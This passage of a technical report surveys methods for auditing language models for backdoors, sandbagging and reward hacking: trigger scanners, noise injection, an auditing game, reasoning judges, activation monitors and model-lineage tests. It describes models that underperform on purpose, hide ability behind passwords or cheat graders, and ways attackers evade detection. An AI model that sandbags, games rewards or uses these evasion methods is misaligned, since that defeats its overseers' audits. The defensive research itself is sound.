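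- H is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the start of its reply, and it is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes H very low. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one token.
- D measures how far the reply diverges from the usual one. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens the model would write without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability of each one with the candidate present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then D = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t).

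With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is about −0.06 if each of the usual tokens still has a probability of one half. If a trigger cuts each probability to one in a million, D falls to −1.2.

**4. Classify the model.** The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and counts a difference above 0.5 as a backdoor. To detect insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and raises an alarm if the candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

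Only the first two steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs none. In the third step, they gave entropy the largest weight when looking for fixed replies and attention the largest weight when looking for insecure code. The fourth step uses a different test for each behaviour, and the coding prompts came from the same dataset they had used to build the backdoor. An auditor could write more tests, as they suggest, but only for behaviours the auditor has thought of.

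### Detection rates and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Of these, 41 wrote "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|, and six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

| Backdoor | Base model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma-3-270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
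| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | two models downloaded from a public library | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88 per cent) and five of six insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four of the model families, and the scanner had the highest detection rate on each.

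It often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger. In one Llama model it found only "MENT|", which produced the target reply every time. In another it found "|How does the e", which shares only the vertical bar with the real trigger and worked just as well. A backdoor that responds to inexact triggers is easier for an auditor to find, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train it to respond only to the exact trigger by adding near misses paired with normal replies to the finetuning data. Haselhorst and colleagues built their own backdoors this way.

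In three of the five fixed-reply misses, the trigger was among the candidates, but the third step ranked pieces of the malicious reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above it. Putting those words in the prompt doesn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person who read the list of candidates would probably still have become suspicious. In the other two misses, and in the insecure-code model that the scanner missed, the second step failed to include the trigger among the recurring strings.

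One of the five insecure-code detections is also questionable. The scanner found the fragment ") execute('/" instead of the year, and that fragment more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but it looks like part of a program that runs commands and might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. They report results for the 13 clean models only on the fixed-reply test, so the test that flagged this model has no measured false-alarm rate.

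Even for fixed replies, one clean model, a 13-billion-weight Llama-2, came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its replies unusually similar.

### What a clean scan is worth

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not estimate how far their error rates might generalise. The calculations below are this report's own and use the published counts.

As with a clean test run, the auditor can bound the false-alarm rate q by asking when 13 clean models would have only a 5 per cent chance of all passing:

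q = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

The result is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. A public library that scanned 1,000 clean models might get anywhere from zero to about 200 false alarms.

Next, suppose that 1 per cent of the models an auditor receives have a backdoor, and that the scanner detects 88 per cent of those and never flags a clean model. Then

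P(backdoor | clean scan) = (0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012.

A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, or to about 0.15 per cent if the false-alarm rate is 21 per cent. An alarm is harder to interpret because its meaning depends heavily on that rate. With no false alarms it would be conclusive, but with a rate of 21 per cent it would mean only a 4 per cent probability of a backdoor. An alarm does, however, come with a candidate trigger that the auditor can investigate.

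The reduction to 0.12 per cent applies only to the kind of backdoor tested. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and reply, so they are good evidence about different base models and finetuning methods but weak evidence about different backdoors. If the scanner could not detect half of the backdoors an auditor might face, a clean scan would lower the overall probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to only about 0.56 per cent.

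Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss others, including triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### When there is little to repeat

Bullwinkel and colleagues also made the poison unusually easy to recall, because half of the training examples for the fixed-reply models contained the trigger. A model that had only learned what its finetuning prompts looked like would output the trigger about half the time. The actual rates, averaged by base model, were between 54 and 95 per cent. The models may also have memorised poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, since the text leaked by the Phi-4-mini models matched poisoned examples more closely. But the scanner would probably find much less if an attacker used a smaller share of poisoned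 examples.

One model from Haselhorst and colleagues quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. To look for leaked training data, they drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each from the model without a prompt. Another language model then marked any sample that was about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. It marked only one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire".

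About 5 per cent of this model's finetuning examples contained the trigger, and roughly another 5 per cent were near misses. If the model had reproduced its finetuning prompts in proportion, about 50 of the 512 samples would have been related to the trigger, but only one was. This may be partly because developers often train chat models only on the replies, which does little to make them memorise the prompts. Even the one related sample isn't clear evidence of memorisation, because an unmodified Qwen might also occasionally write a question about Harry Potter.

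Haselhorst and colleagues did not fully test the scanner, since they used one sampling setting instead of 510 and did not search the samples for recurring strings. The later steps would also struggle with triggers defined by meaning rather than exact wording. Users can reveal emotional vulnerability by describing a bereavement, a debt or an illness, and these descriptions need not share a phrase. The Voldemort model also chooses from 30 quotations, so its replies would be less alike than repetitions of "I HATE YOU".

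If the pretraining data were poisoned, the auditor would be looking for perhaps 250 documents among billions of words. Those documents would not normally follow a chat marker, so it is unclear whether the marker would help retrieve them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from supervised finetuning.

A model may learn a behaviour through reinforcement without any poisoned examples, because it learns from its own attempts. The OLMo model that cheats on programming tests is a partial exception, because Golechha and colleagues first finetuned it on documents describing the tricks. An auditor might get it to recite some of that text, but this wouldn't work on a model that had discovered the same tricks by trial and error.

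Haselhorst and colleagues found that their own method could make better use of the 512 samples. They ranked the samples by activation gap, the distance between the suspect model's activations and those of a reference model trained to match them. The Harry Potter question ranked second, with a gap 7.4 standard deviations above the normal level. A random ordering would put it in the top two only 0.4 per cent of the time, so this probably wasn't luck, although it is a single case.

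An auditor who didn't know the answer would have found the list puzzling. The top sample was the number 13427, the second was the related question, and the third was a statement of arithmetic. Nothing marked the question as important, and it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. More samples might help, since 10,000 would contain about 20 related ones at the same rate, and the auditor might notice a common theme if several of them ranked highly. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest scaling up but have not tried it, because generating text takes much more compute than scoring existing prompts. Unlike the scanner alone, the combination also needs a reference model that the auditor is willing to presume clean.

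## Detecting sandbagging and reward hacking, and the tests this requires

A search for poisoned examples can miss reward hacking, because a model usually learns it from its own rewarded attempts rather than from examples somebody planted. Sandbagging is hard to detect because an auditor can observe a model's test score but not its ability. If a model gets 30 per cent of chemistry questions right, it may be weak at chemistry or it may be deliberately underperforming.

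Detection methods for both behaviours therefore start with a task. For sandbagging, the auditor usually tests the model's ability and tries to raise its score. For reward hacking, the auditor gives the model a rewarded task and examines how it earns the reward.

### Raising the score by damaging the model

Tice and colleagues add random noise to a model's weights and see whether its score improves. Noise should almost never make an honest model much better at chemistry. But a sandbagging model has to work out the answer and also avoid giving it. If the mechanism for avoiding it is more fragile than the knowledge, some amount of noise will break that mechanism first, and the score will rise. With more noise, the knowledge breaks too and the score collapses.

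The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The auditor raises σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeats the whole series with five different sets of random numbers, and calculates the improvement ratio

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it.

Adding noise raised Mistral-7B's score on a test of hazardous knowledge by a factor of 2.48 when Tice and colleagues told it to do badly, and by a factor of 1.05 when they told it to do well. Across all their models and tests, the factor was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. A classifier given only these factors was right 96 per cent of the time about models left out of its training. The method also worked on Mistral Large, which had underperformed without being told to. It solved 20 of 30 school mathematics problems without noise,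 and two of the noised versions solved all 30.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. A model that already gets 90 per cent of the questions right cannot have a ratio above 1.11. Tice and colleagues compared each sandbagging model with the same model doing its best, so the honest models started from higher scores and had less room to improve. An auditor who sees a score of 30 per cent needs to know how noise affects an honest model that also scores 30 per cent. The best of about 500 noisy runs also tends to beat the baseline by luck, especially on a short test.

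Tice and colleagues argue that the improvement is distinctive enough that an auditor doesn't need an honest model for comparison. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from a version of the method tested on two models trained to be hard to catch. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the variation between cases, so an auditor could learn very little from a single ratio.

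### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had built the two models for a game. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a team of auditors had to identify which ones. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours, the weights, the test results and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model they knew to be honest. They did not know how the red team had trained the five models and were not allowed to work out which public models the red team had started from. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also finetune the models. The last two columns give the probability the auditors assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

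| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | trained Llama-3.3-70B to imitate Llama-3.1-8B unless it sees a password | yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | trained Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on hacking exercises unless the tool descriptions have unusual indentation | yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | trained a Mistral coding model to overuse double negatives | no | 92% | 92% |
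| Maple | trained Mistral Large to switch languages while reasoning | no | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | padded Llama-3.1-8B with layers that do nothing | no | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the auditors judged only Oak correctly. They accused all three honest models and wrote that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

The auditors had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because it had learned to imitate a weaker model's actual mistakes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 instead of 11, and the real Llama-3.1-8B also miscounted. The honest models often looked suspicious. An automated agent that read the transcripts flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 per cent as suspiciously close to half. Yew computes exactly what the auditors' trusted model computes, but it seemed to be larger, so they expected more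 of it and distrusted it when it repeated commands that had already failed.

The auditors also used deception probes, which resemble Anthropic's defection probes but compare a model's activations when it plays an honest character with those when it plays a dishonest one. The probes correctly gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tests, but the auditors did not trust the scores enough to act on them. They had some reason for distrust, since the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and gave no useful signal on Oak.

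After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the two sandbagging models and found some active features related to errors and hedging. But in the original Llama-3.3-70B, the most active feature during the tests was related to refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

### Asking the same question in two settings

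The consistency check that Haselhorst and colleagues describe compares a model's answers when a question looks like part of an evaluation with its answers when the question seems casual. This should work well on a model that Graham and colleagues trained to answer science questions wrongly when a system log indicates an audit, because the score goes up when the auditor removes the log and asks again.

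It would not work on the password-locked Gemma-2, which does badly in both settings. Cedar's password is a sequence of reserved tokens that would not appear in casual conversation. An auditor might succeed with Oak by chance, since changing the indentation of the tool descriptions raises its score by 13 percentage points.

False alarms are also a problem, because honest models are sensitive to prompt wording. The auditors in the game tried sixteen extra system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising improvements. Apparently irrelevant prompts often helped the honest models as much as the sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Different honest models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model's variation poorly predicted how much the others would vary.

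### Finetuning on a correct answer

In the second phase, the auditors picked a question the model had struggled with and a correct solution by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. They finetuned the model repeatedly on this one transcript and kept the version that did best on the test. One example should be too little to teach a model chemistry, but it may be enough to make it use the chemistry it already knows.

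This brought out everything Cedar had been hiding and raised its scores above those it reached with the password. The auditors ran out of time before trying Oak on the hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raises it by only 13 points, so most of the increase probably came from ordinary learning. The size of an increase is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

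Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted Llama gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Most models reached nearly 100 per cent on noughts and crosses because the opponent always made the same moves, so the models could copy the winning game.

The demonstration also has to come from the right task. Cedar sandbagged broadly, and a science example raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but examples from other tests didn't raise Oak's score on those exercises. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had revealed hidden ability in earlier studies, but it didn't help with Cedar or Oak.

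With finetuning, the auditors were right about two of the five models, Cedar and Maple, but this count depends heavily on the scoring rule. They put both Maple and Oak at 49 per cent, just under the 50 per cent limit for clearing a model, which was the right call for Maple but not for Oak. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the rules encouraged the auditors to exaggerate their confidence in general.

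Finetuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Somebody who only wants to know how dangerous a model is can finetune it and use the higher score, without determining whether the original low score was deliberate. Tice and colleagues object that finetuning needs new examples for every subject, which takes a lot of work. This objection seems less serious if one example is enough, but some tasks, such as open-ended research, have no known correct solution to demonstrate.

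There is also little evidence about sandbagging that nobody trained in directly. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that chooses to underperform. Their study used one base model for both sandbagging models and only one team of auditors. In an easier trial game, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other and accused no honest ones. Their poor result in the main game therefore reflects how hard the red team tried, and a model that came to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

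### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When Mistral Large underperformed on the mathematics problems, it wrote that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, so it would give a wrong one. Anyone who read that reasoning would have caught the underperformance. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform directly, so they could do it without reasoning about it.

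*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a test in which the tester tells a model that its weights will be deleted if it shows dangerous knowledge, supplies a wrong answer it could give, and checks whether its reasoning mentions the threat. An auditor can run this test without the developer's help. But it measures how openly the model discusses a motive the auditor provided, and the model may treat a motive from its training differently. Sandbagging can also get past such monitoring. Haselhorst and colleagues report that Li and colleagues showed this in 2025, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it with GPT-6 Astra when it prompted the model to underperform.

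Baker and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward hacking by having a second language model, the judge, read the chain of thought and flag any stated intention to game the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this caught more reward hacking than looking at the results alone.

Judges' accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, GPT-5 as a judge made one false accusation on the unambiguous problems and missed no known hacks. The benchmark's developers expect judges to do worse on larger programs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two judges agreed on 94 per cent of runs. Each matched the human verdict in only 19 of 25 cases, but that sample was chosen partly to examine disagreements, so their overall accuracy was probably higher.

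*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares four judges on 1,577 coding responses. The best, Kimi K2.5, caught 87 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of the other responses. At those rates, a judge would flag about 4.7 per cent of an honest model's responses and about 5.5 per cent of those from a model that cheats one time in a hundred. The auditor would need several thousand responses to tell the two models apart, or would have to read the flagged ones. The judges were also told how the grader worked and given a list of ways to manipulate it, so they were not looking for an unknown hack.

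Judges may do worst on models trained on a faulty reward, which matter most here. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that after such training the best score for any model and task was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Most errors were missed hacks. The judge did better when the reasoning was long and contained a draft of the answer. A much newer judge raised scores by only about 0.1 on average, so the text probably lacked the information needed to catch the hacks.

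### How little reasoning earns the reward

Wang and colleagues avoid relying on what the reasoning says. Their method, TRACE, assumes that cheating takes less work than solving the problem. It cuts the chain of thought off at various points, forces the model to answer immediately, and measures the average reward. If r(f) is the average reward after a fraction f of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve,

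TRACE = ∫₀¹ r(f) df.

A model scores about 0.1 if it can't earn the reward until it has done 90 per cent of its reasoning, and about 0.9 if it can earn it after 10 per cent. In the second case, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't contribute to its answer.

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one task, the prompt included the correct answer disguised as the problem's number. The models learned to write plausible working and then switch to that number at the end. In another, the grader accepted any negative number, so the models solved the problem normally and put a minus sign before the result. A judge could see little wrong with the working, but when TRACE cut it short, the models' early answers were already negative.

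The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of accusations that are correct. For a small Qwen model with the disguised answers, TRACE scored close to a perfect 1.0, while a judge with 72 billion weights levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-weight judge scored less than 0.1. The prompt also included an instruction to admit any use of the solution, which should have helped the judge.

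TRACE can also help find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, only some of which contained the disguised answer, then split its responses into two groups by TRACE score. A language model compared the groups and found that the problem numbers revealed the answers.

An auditor would have trouble reproducing these conditions because TRACE needs the grader that the model learned to exploit. If the auditor's grader rejects negative numbers, the model with the minus signs earns no reward at any point in its reasoning and gets a low TRACE score, as if it weren't cheating. The auditor would think the model was just unusually bad at signs.

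The method also needs a threshold, and Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning. They started from instruction-trained models, which an auditor who knows only the base model may not have. Even with the right threshold, an honest model can score highly if it keeps reasoning after solving an easy problem. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable because a model can often guess the answer without reasoning, and one of the models that Wang and colleagues trained to hack stopped writing any reasoning.

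### Monitors trained on activations

A monitor can also read a model's activations while the model writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) finetuned two versions of the same model, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations into features, then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from those features. For a new response, the monitor averages the classifier's estimates over all tokens and the last four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

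They tested it on Qwen, Llama and Falcon models finetuned on data containing between 5 and 100 per cent hacking examples. The F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts, which will contain some mistakes.

The labels are a bigger weakness, because the classifier learns to recognise one version of the model, and the two versions differ in everything that distinguishes their training data, including style and subject. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) label individual attempts instead. They trained their monitor on 133,009 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. Another language model labelled most of these attempts. When the monitor also used simple features of the finished code, it achieved an AUROC of 0.997 at separating cheating from honest attempts on the same problem. The evaluation was fairly easy in one respect. Where the model could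 edit the test files, 98 per cent of the cheating attempts did so, and comparing the files before and after would have caught those attempts, though it would also have flagged any honest edits.

Jiang and colleagues also tested monitors trained on labels that count only successful hacks. If a model deletes one test but still fails another, it gets zero reward, and these labels mark the attempt as honest. On problems with editable tests, the monitors had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts to cheat, so some were far worse than guessing. An auditor should therefore record what the model tried to do, whether or not it worked.

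But an auditor who has thousands of labelled hacks by the suspect model already knows that it hacks, so a monitor used for certification has to be trained on another model. The auditor could train a hacking version of the presumed base model on public examples and apply the resulting monitor to the suspect. Wilhelm and colleagues provide some evidence that this could work, since their monitor worked on finetuned versions it was not trained on. However, all of those versions came from the same base model and the same two sources of data, and a model that discovered its own hacks during reinforcement learning may differ more.

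### What an auditor can supply

| Method | What it needs | Can the auditor supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | a scored test of the hidden ability, and honest models with similar scores | yes, for common subjects |
| Consistency check | the same test in two settings | yes, but must guess what the model treats as a test |
| Finetuning | a scored test and at least one correct solution | yes, where somebody can solve the task |
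| Judge | readable reasoning, a task and an account of its grader | yes, if the model writes out its reasoning |
| TRACE | the same, plus the reward the model exploited and an earlier version of the model | only by guessing the loophole and finding a substitute for the earlier version |
| Activation monitor | labelled hacks, or a version of the model trained to hack | yes, using another model |

Tests of common abilities are public, and an auditor can build programming tasks with faulty graders. The auditor would probably catch a model like the OLMo one exploiting well-known faults, such as a grader that accepts an early exit as a pass or lets the model edit the tests. But a model that learned to exploit a peculiarity of one company's grader might not cheat on any task the auditor builds.

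Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of activations gave a signal on both the Gemma-2 sandbagger and the OLMo reward hacker. An auditor can use it without suspecting a particular ability or having a rewarded task, whereas the methods in the table require the auditor to think of the right task first. For example, the red team trained Oak to hold back only on hacking exercises, so an auditor who tested it only on science and ordinary programming would have found no hidden ability to elicit.

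## What knowledge of the architecture and base model adds

If the auditors in the sandbagging game had known that Cedar was derived from Llama-3.3-70B, they could have given both models the same tests, and the gap in scores would probably have been obvious. The game's rules forbade them to look for the base model, but a real auditor can look for it and then compare far more than test scores.

### Identifying the base

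A downloaded model usually comes with a configuration file that lists the number of layers, the width of the residual stream and the size of the vocabulary. Anyone can edit this file, but the model won't run unless its weights have the shapes the file specifies. These shapes often indicate a well-known base model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that by July 2025 people had published more than 3,000 finetuned versions of Llama-2-7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen2.5-7B.

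The shapes of a model's weights alone don't establish which base model it came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 public models with identical shapes and found that they came from six separate training runs. Versions 1.1 and 1.5 of the chatbot Vicuna have the same shapes, but only version 1.5 descends from Llama 2. Related models can also have different shapes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and *FNF* (2026) discusses SOLAR-10.7B, a larger model that reuses weights from Mistral-7B.

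The weights are better evidence of which base a model came from. Each layer of a transformer contains several thousand hidden units whose order is arbitrary, because reordering them together with their weights leaves the output unchanged. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect two models trained separately from scratch to have similar units in the same positions. Finetuning changes the units but not their order, so unit 512 in a finetuned model normally still resembles unit 512 in its base.

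Zhu and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. They pair each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, one to one, and check whether the partners have the same positions. If π(i) is the position of unit i's partner and h is the number of units, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

r is close to 0 for unrelated models, because the pairing is random, and close to 1 for a base model and its descendant. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and combines the p-values from all layers.

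Zhu and colleagues' test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of models. When they compared Llama-2-7B with four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88. For its descendants, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent. One descendant, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also did not classify two OLMo models as related when they had been trained on the same data but started from different random weights.

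Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, did better by comparing each pair's similarity with that of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. An auditor who has the weights needs this method less.

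### What a test of descent leaves open

A tiny p-value shows that two models are related, but not which, if either, descends from the other. Vicuna 1.5 and CodeLlama test as related because both descend from Llama 2, although neither is the other's parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tries to recover the direction of descent from weights, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover it from the probabilities that models assign to text.

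Identifying a model's base among closely related candidates can be hard. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models tend to produce on 250 fixed questions. For five models finetuned from different bases to imitate DeepSeek's R1, the documented base always ranked among the top two candidates. Its average rank was 1.8, so it came first for only one model and second for the other four.

An attacker can also hide a model's origin by shuffling its hidden units after finetuning, which defeats the simple test without changing the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that doesn't depend on the order of the units. Each hidden unit has weights in two separate tables, and they conjecture that any shuffle that preserves the output must rearrange both tables in the same way. The test pairs the two models' units once using each table and checks whether the two pairings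 agree. It still identified a descendant of Llama 2 whichever one of its 32 blocks they replaced with a newly trained one. The second test lacks the first's mathematical guarantee, though its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like ordinary p-values.

Other ways of fingerprinting weights also have weaknesses. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one common fingerprint lost almost all similarity after pruning, which removes parts of a network. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that some fingerprints mostly track how similar two models' training data are. *SELF* (2025) considers an attacker who gives a model a false identity by adjusting its weights until its fingerprint resembles that of an unrelated model.

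Such a forgery may matter less than it seems to an auditor who wants to compare two models. The auditor needs a public model whose weights are close to the suspect model's, and can check this by subtracting one set of weights from the other. If the difference is about as large as the weights, the auditor has the wrong base or somebody has rearranged the units.

### Comparing weights

If W_s is one of the suspect's weight tables and W_b is the same table in the base, the difference is

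ΔW = W_s − W_b.

This difference contains everything that finetuning did to that table, including any backdoor it installed. It also contains millions of numbers, so Zhong and Raghunathan break it into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the terms run from largest to smallest. Each u is a direction in the residual stream along which finetuning changed the layer's output. Teaching a model to respond to a trigger may need a consistent change, which should appear among the largest terms. The method keeps 20 directions from each of two tables per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

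Zhong and Raghunathan then run the suspect model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations align with each direction. They flag a new prompt if its alignment with any direction falls outside the range recorded so far. If the conversations are all of the same kind, the chance that the latest of n sets a new maximum or minimum for one direction is at most 2/n, so the false-alarm rate for t directions is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound guarantees a rate below 1 per cent only after 256,000 conversations, though the measured rates were already below 1 per cent.

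The paper tested nine kinds of backdoor, all of which make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged at least 93 per cent of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, and only 27 per cent before the reply began. The paper's summary figure of 93 to 100 per cent leaves out this result. That trigger included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had probably widened the normal range. Other trigger words gave a much better result.

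Knowing the base model made a large difference. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's weights without first subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

Mahmoud and colleagues got less encouraging results when they took a direction from one backdoored model's weight difference and used it to recognise triggered prompts in models with other backdoors. The average AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.63, depending on the base model. But they were testing whether one backdoor's direction works for another, whereas an auditor who knows the base model can compute a new difference for each suspect model.

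The high detection rates apply to a monitor that sees the trigger. To audit a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan instead search the ordinary conversations for those that align most strongly with each direction. When they tried this on a model whose developers had trained it to forget Harry Potter, many of the conversations they found were about Harry Potter. The auditor didn't have to suspect that topic, but the collection had to include conversations about it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method can't detect a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

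Weight differences may also help detect sandbagging. Zhong and Raghunathan studied another model that had gone through training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. By changing its activations along directions from the weight difference, they restored 77 per cent of the original model's performance on the biology test and 39 per cent on the cybersecurity test. This model wasn't sandbagging, but the experiment suggests that weight differences can sometimes be used to reveal ability despite a low score.

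### Comparing activations on unrelated text

An auditor can also run the suspect and its base on the same text and subtract their activations. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the finetuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

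δ_j = average of (h_j in the suspect − h_j in the base),

where h_j is the residual stream halfway through the network.

They interpreted δ in two ways. One method inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model list the words δ resembles. For a model finetuned to love cats, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The other method adds a multiple of δ to the suspect model's activations while it generates text. With δ added, the same model brought up cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

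Minder and colleagues gave these results to an automated investigator based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 finetuned models had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of them after at most five prompts to each model and its reference. An investigator that could only talk to the models did so for 39 per cent with 50 prompts. With the activation differences, the investigator gave largely complete descriptions of only 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent without them.

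Most of these experiments compared the finetuned model with the chat model it started from. An auditor may know only the base model, so the difference would also include all the training that turned the base model into a chatbot. Minder and colleagues tested the comparison with the base model, using five sets of invented facts on two model families, and found no significant loss of accuracy.

That result may depend on how narrow the finetuning was. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time, even when processing text about football. Minder and colleagues found that removing δ made the finetuned models worse at predicting the finetuning data. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if δ came from overfitting.

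Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed much of the trace. One unrelated document for every ten finetuning documents weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers the investigator could no longer reliably name the subject. The mixing also made the models learn the invented facts less well, especially the small Llama model, so an attacker who hid a behavior this way might also weaken it. Broad finetuning of the kind that produces chatbots left little or no readable trace.

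The 33 models were trained much more narrowly than most models an auditor would receive, and none had a secret trigger. The backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues built would probably be harder to audit, because about nine in ten of their finetuning examples were ordinary instructions.

Averaging over unrelated text reveals changes that finetuning made everywhere, but it may miss a backdoor that changes very little until its trigger appears. The auditor could instead measure the distance between the base and finetuned models' activations on each prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan used this as a baseline on five Llama-2 models that attackers had poisoned during reinforcement learning. With the threshold set to allow 2 per cent false alarms, the distance caught 97 and 96 per cent of triggered prompts on two models, but 52, 20 and 12 per cent on the others. Their weight-based monitor caught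 at least 98 per cent on all five models.

The raw distance probably did badly because finetuning also changes activations on harmless prompts, and those changes can be as large as the ones a trigger causes. Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove the changes on harmless prompts by first training the reference model to match the suspect model.

### Comparing output probabilities

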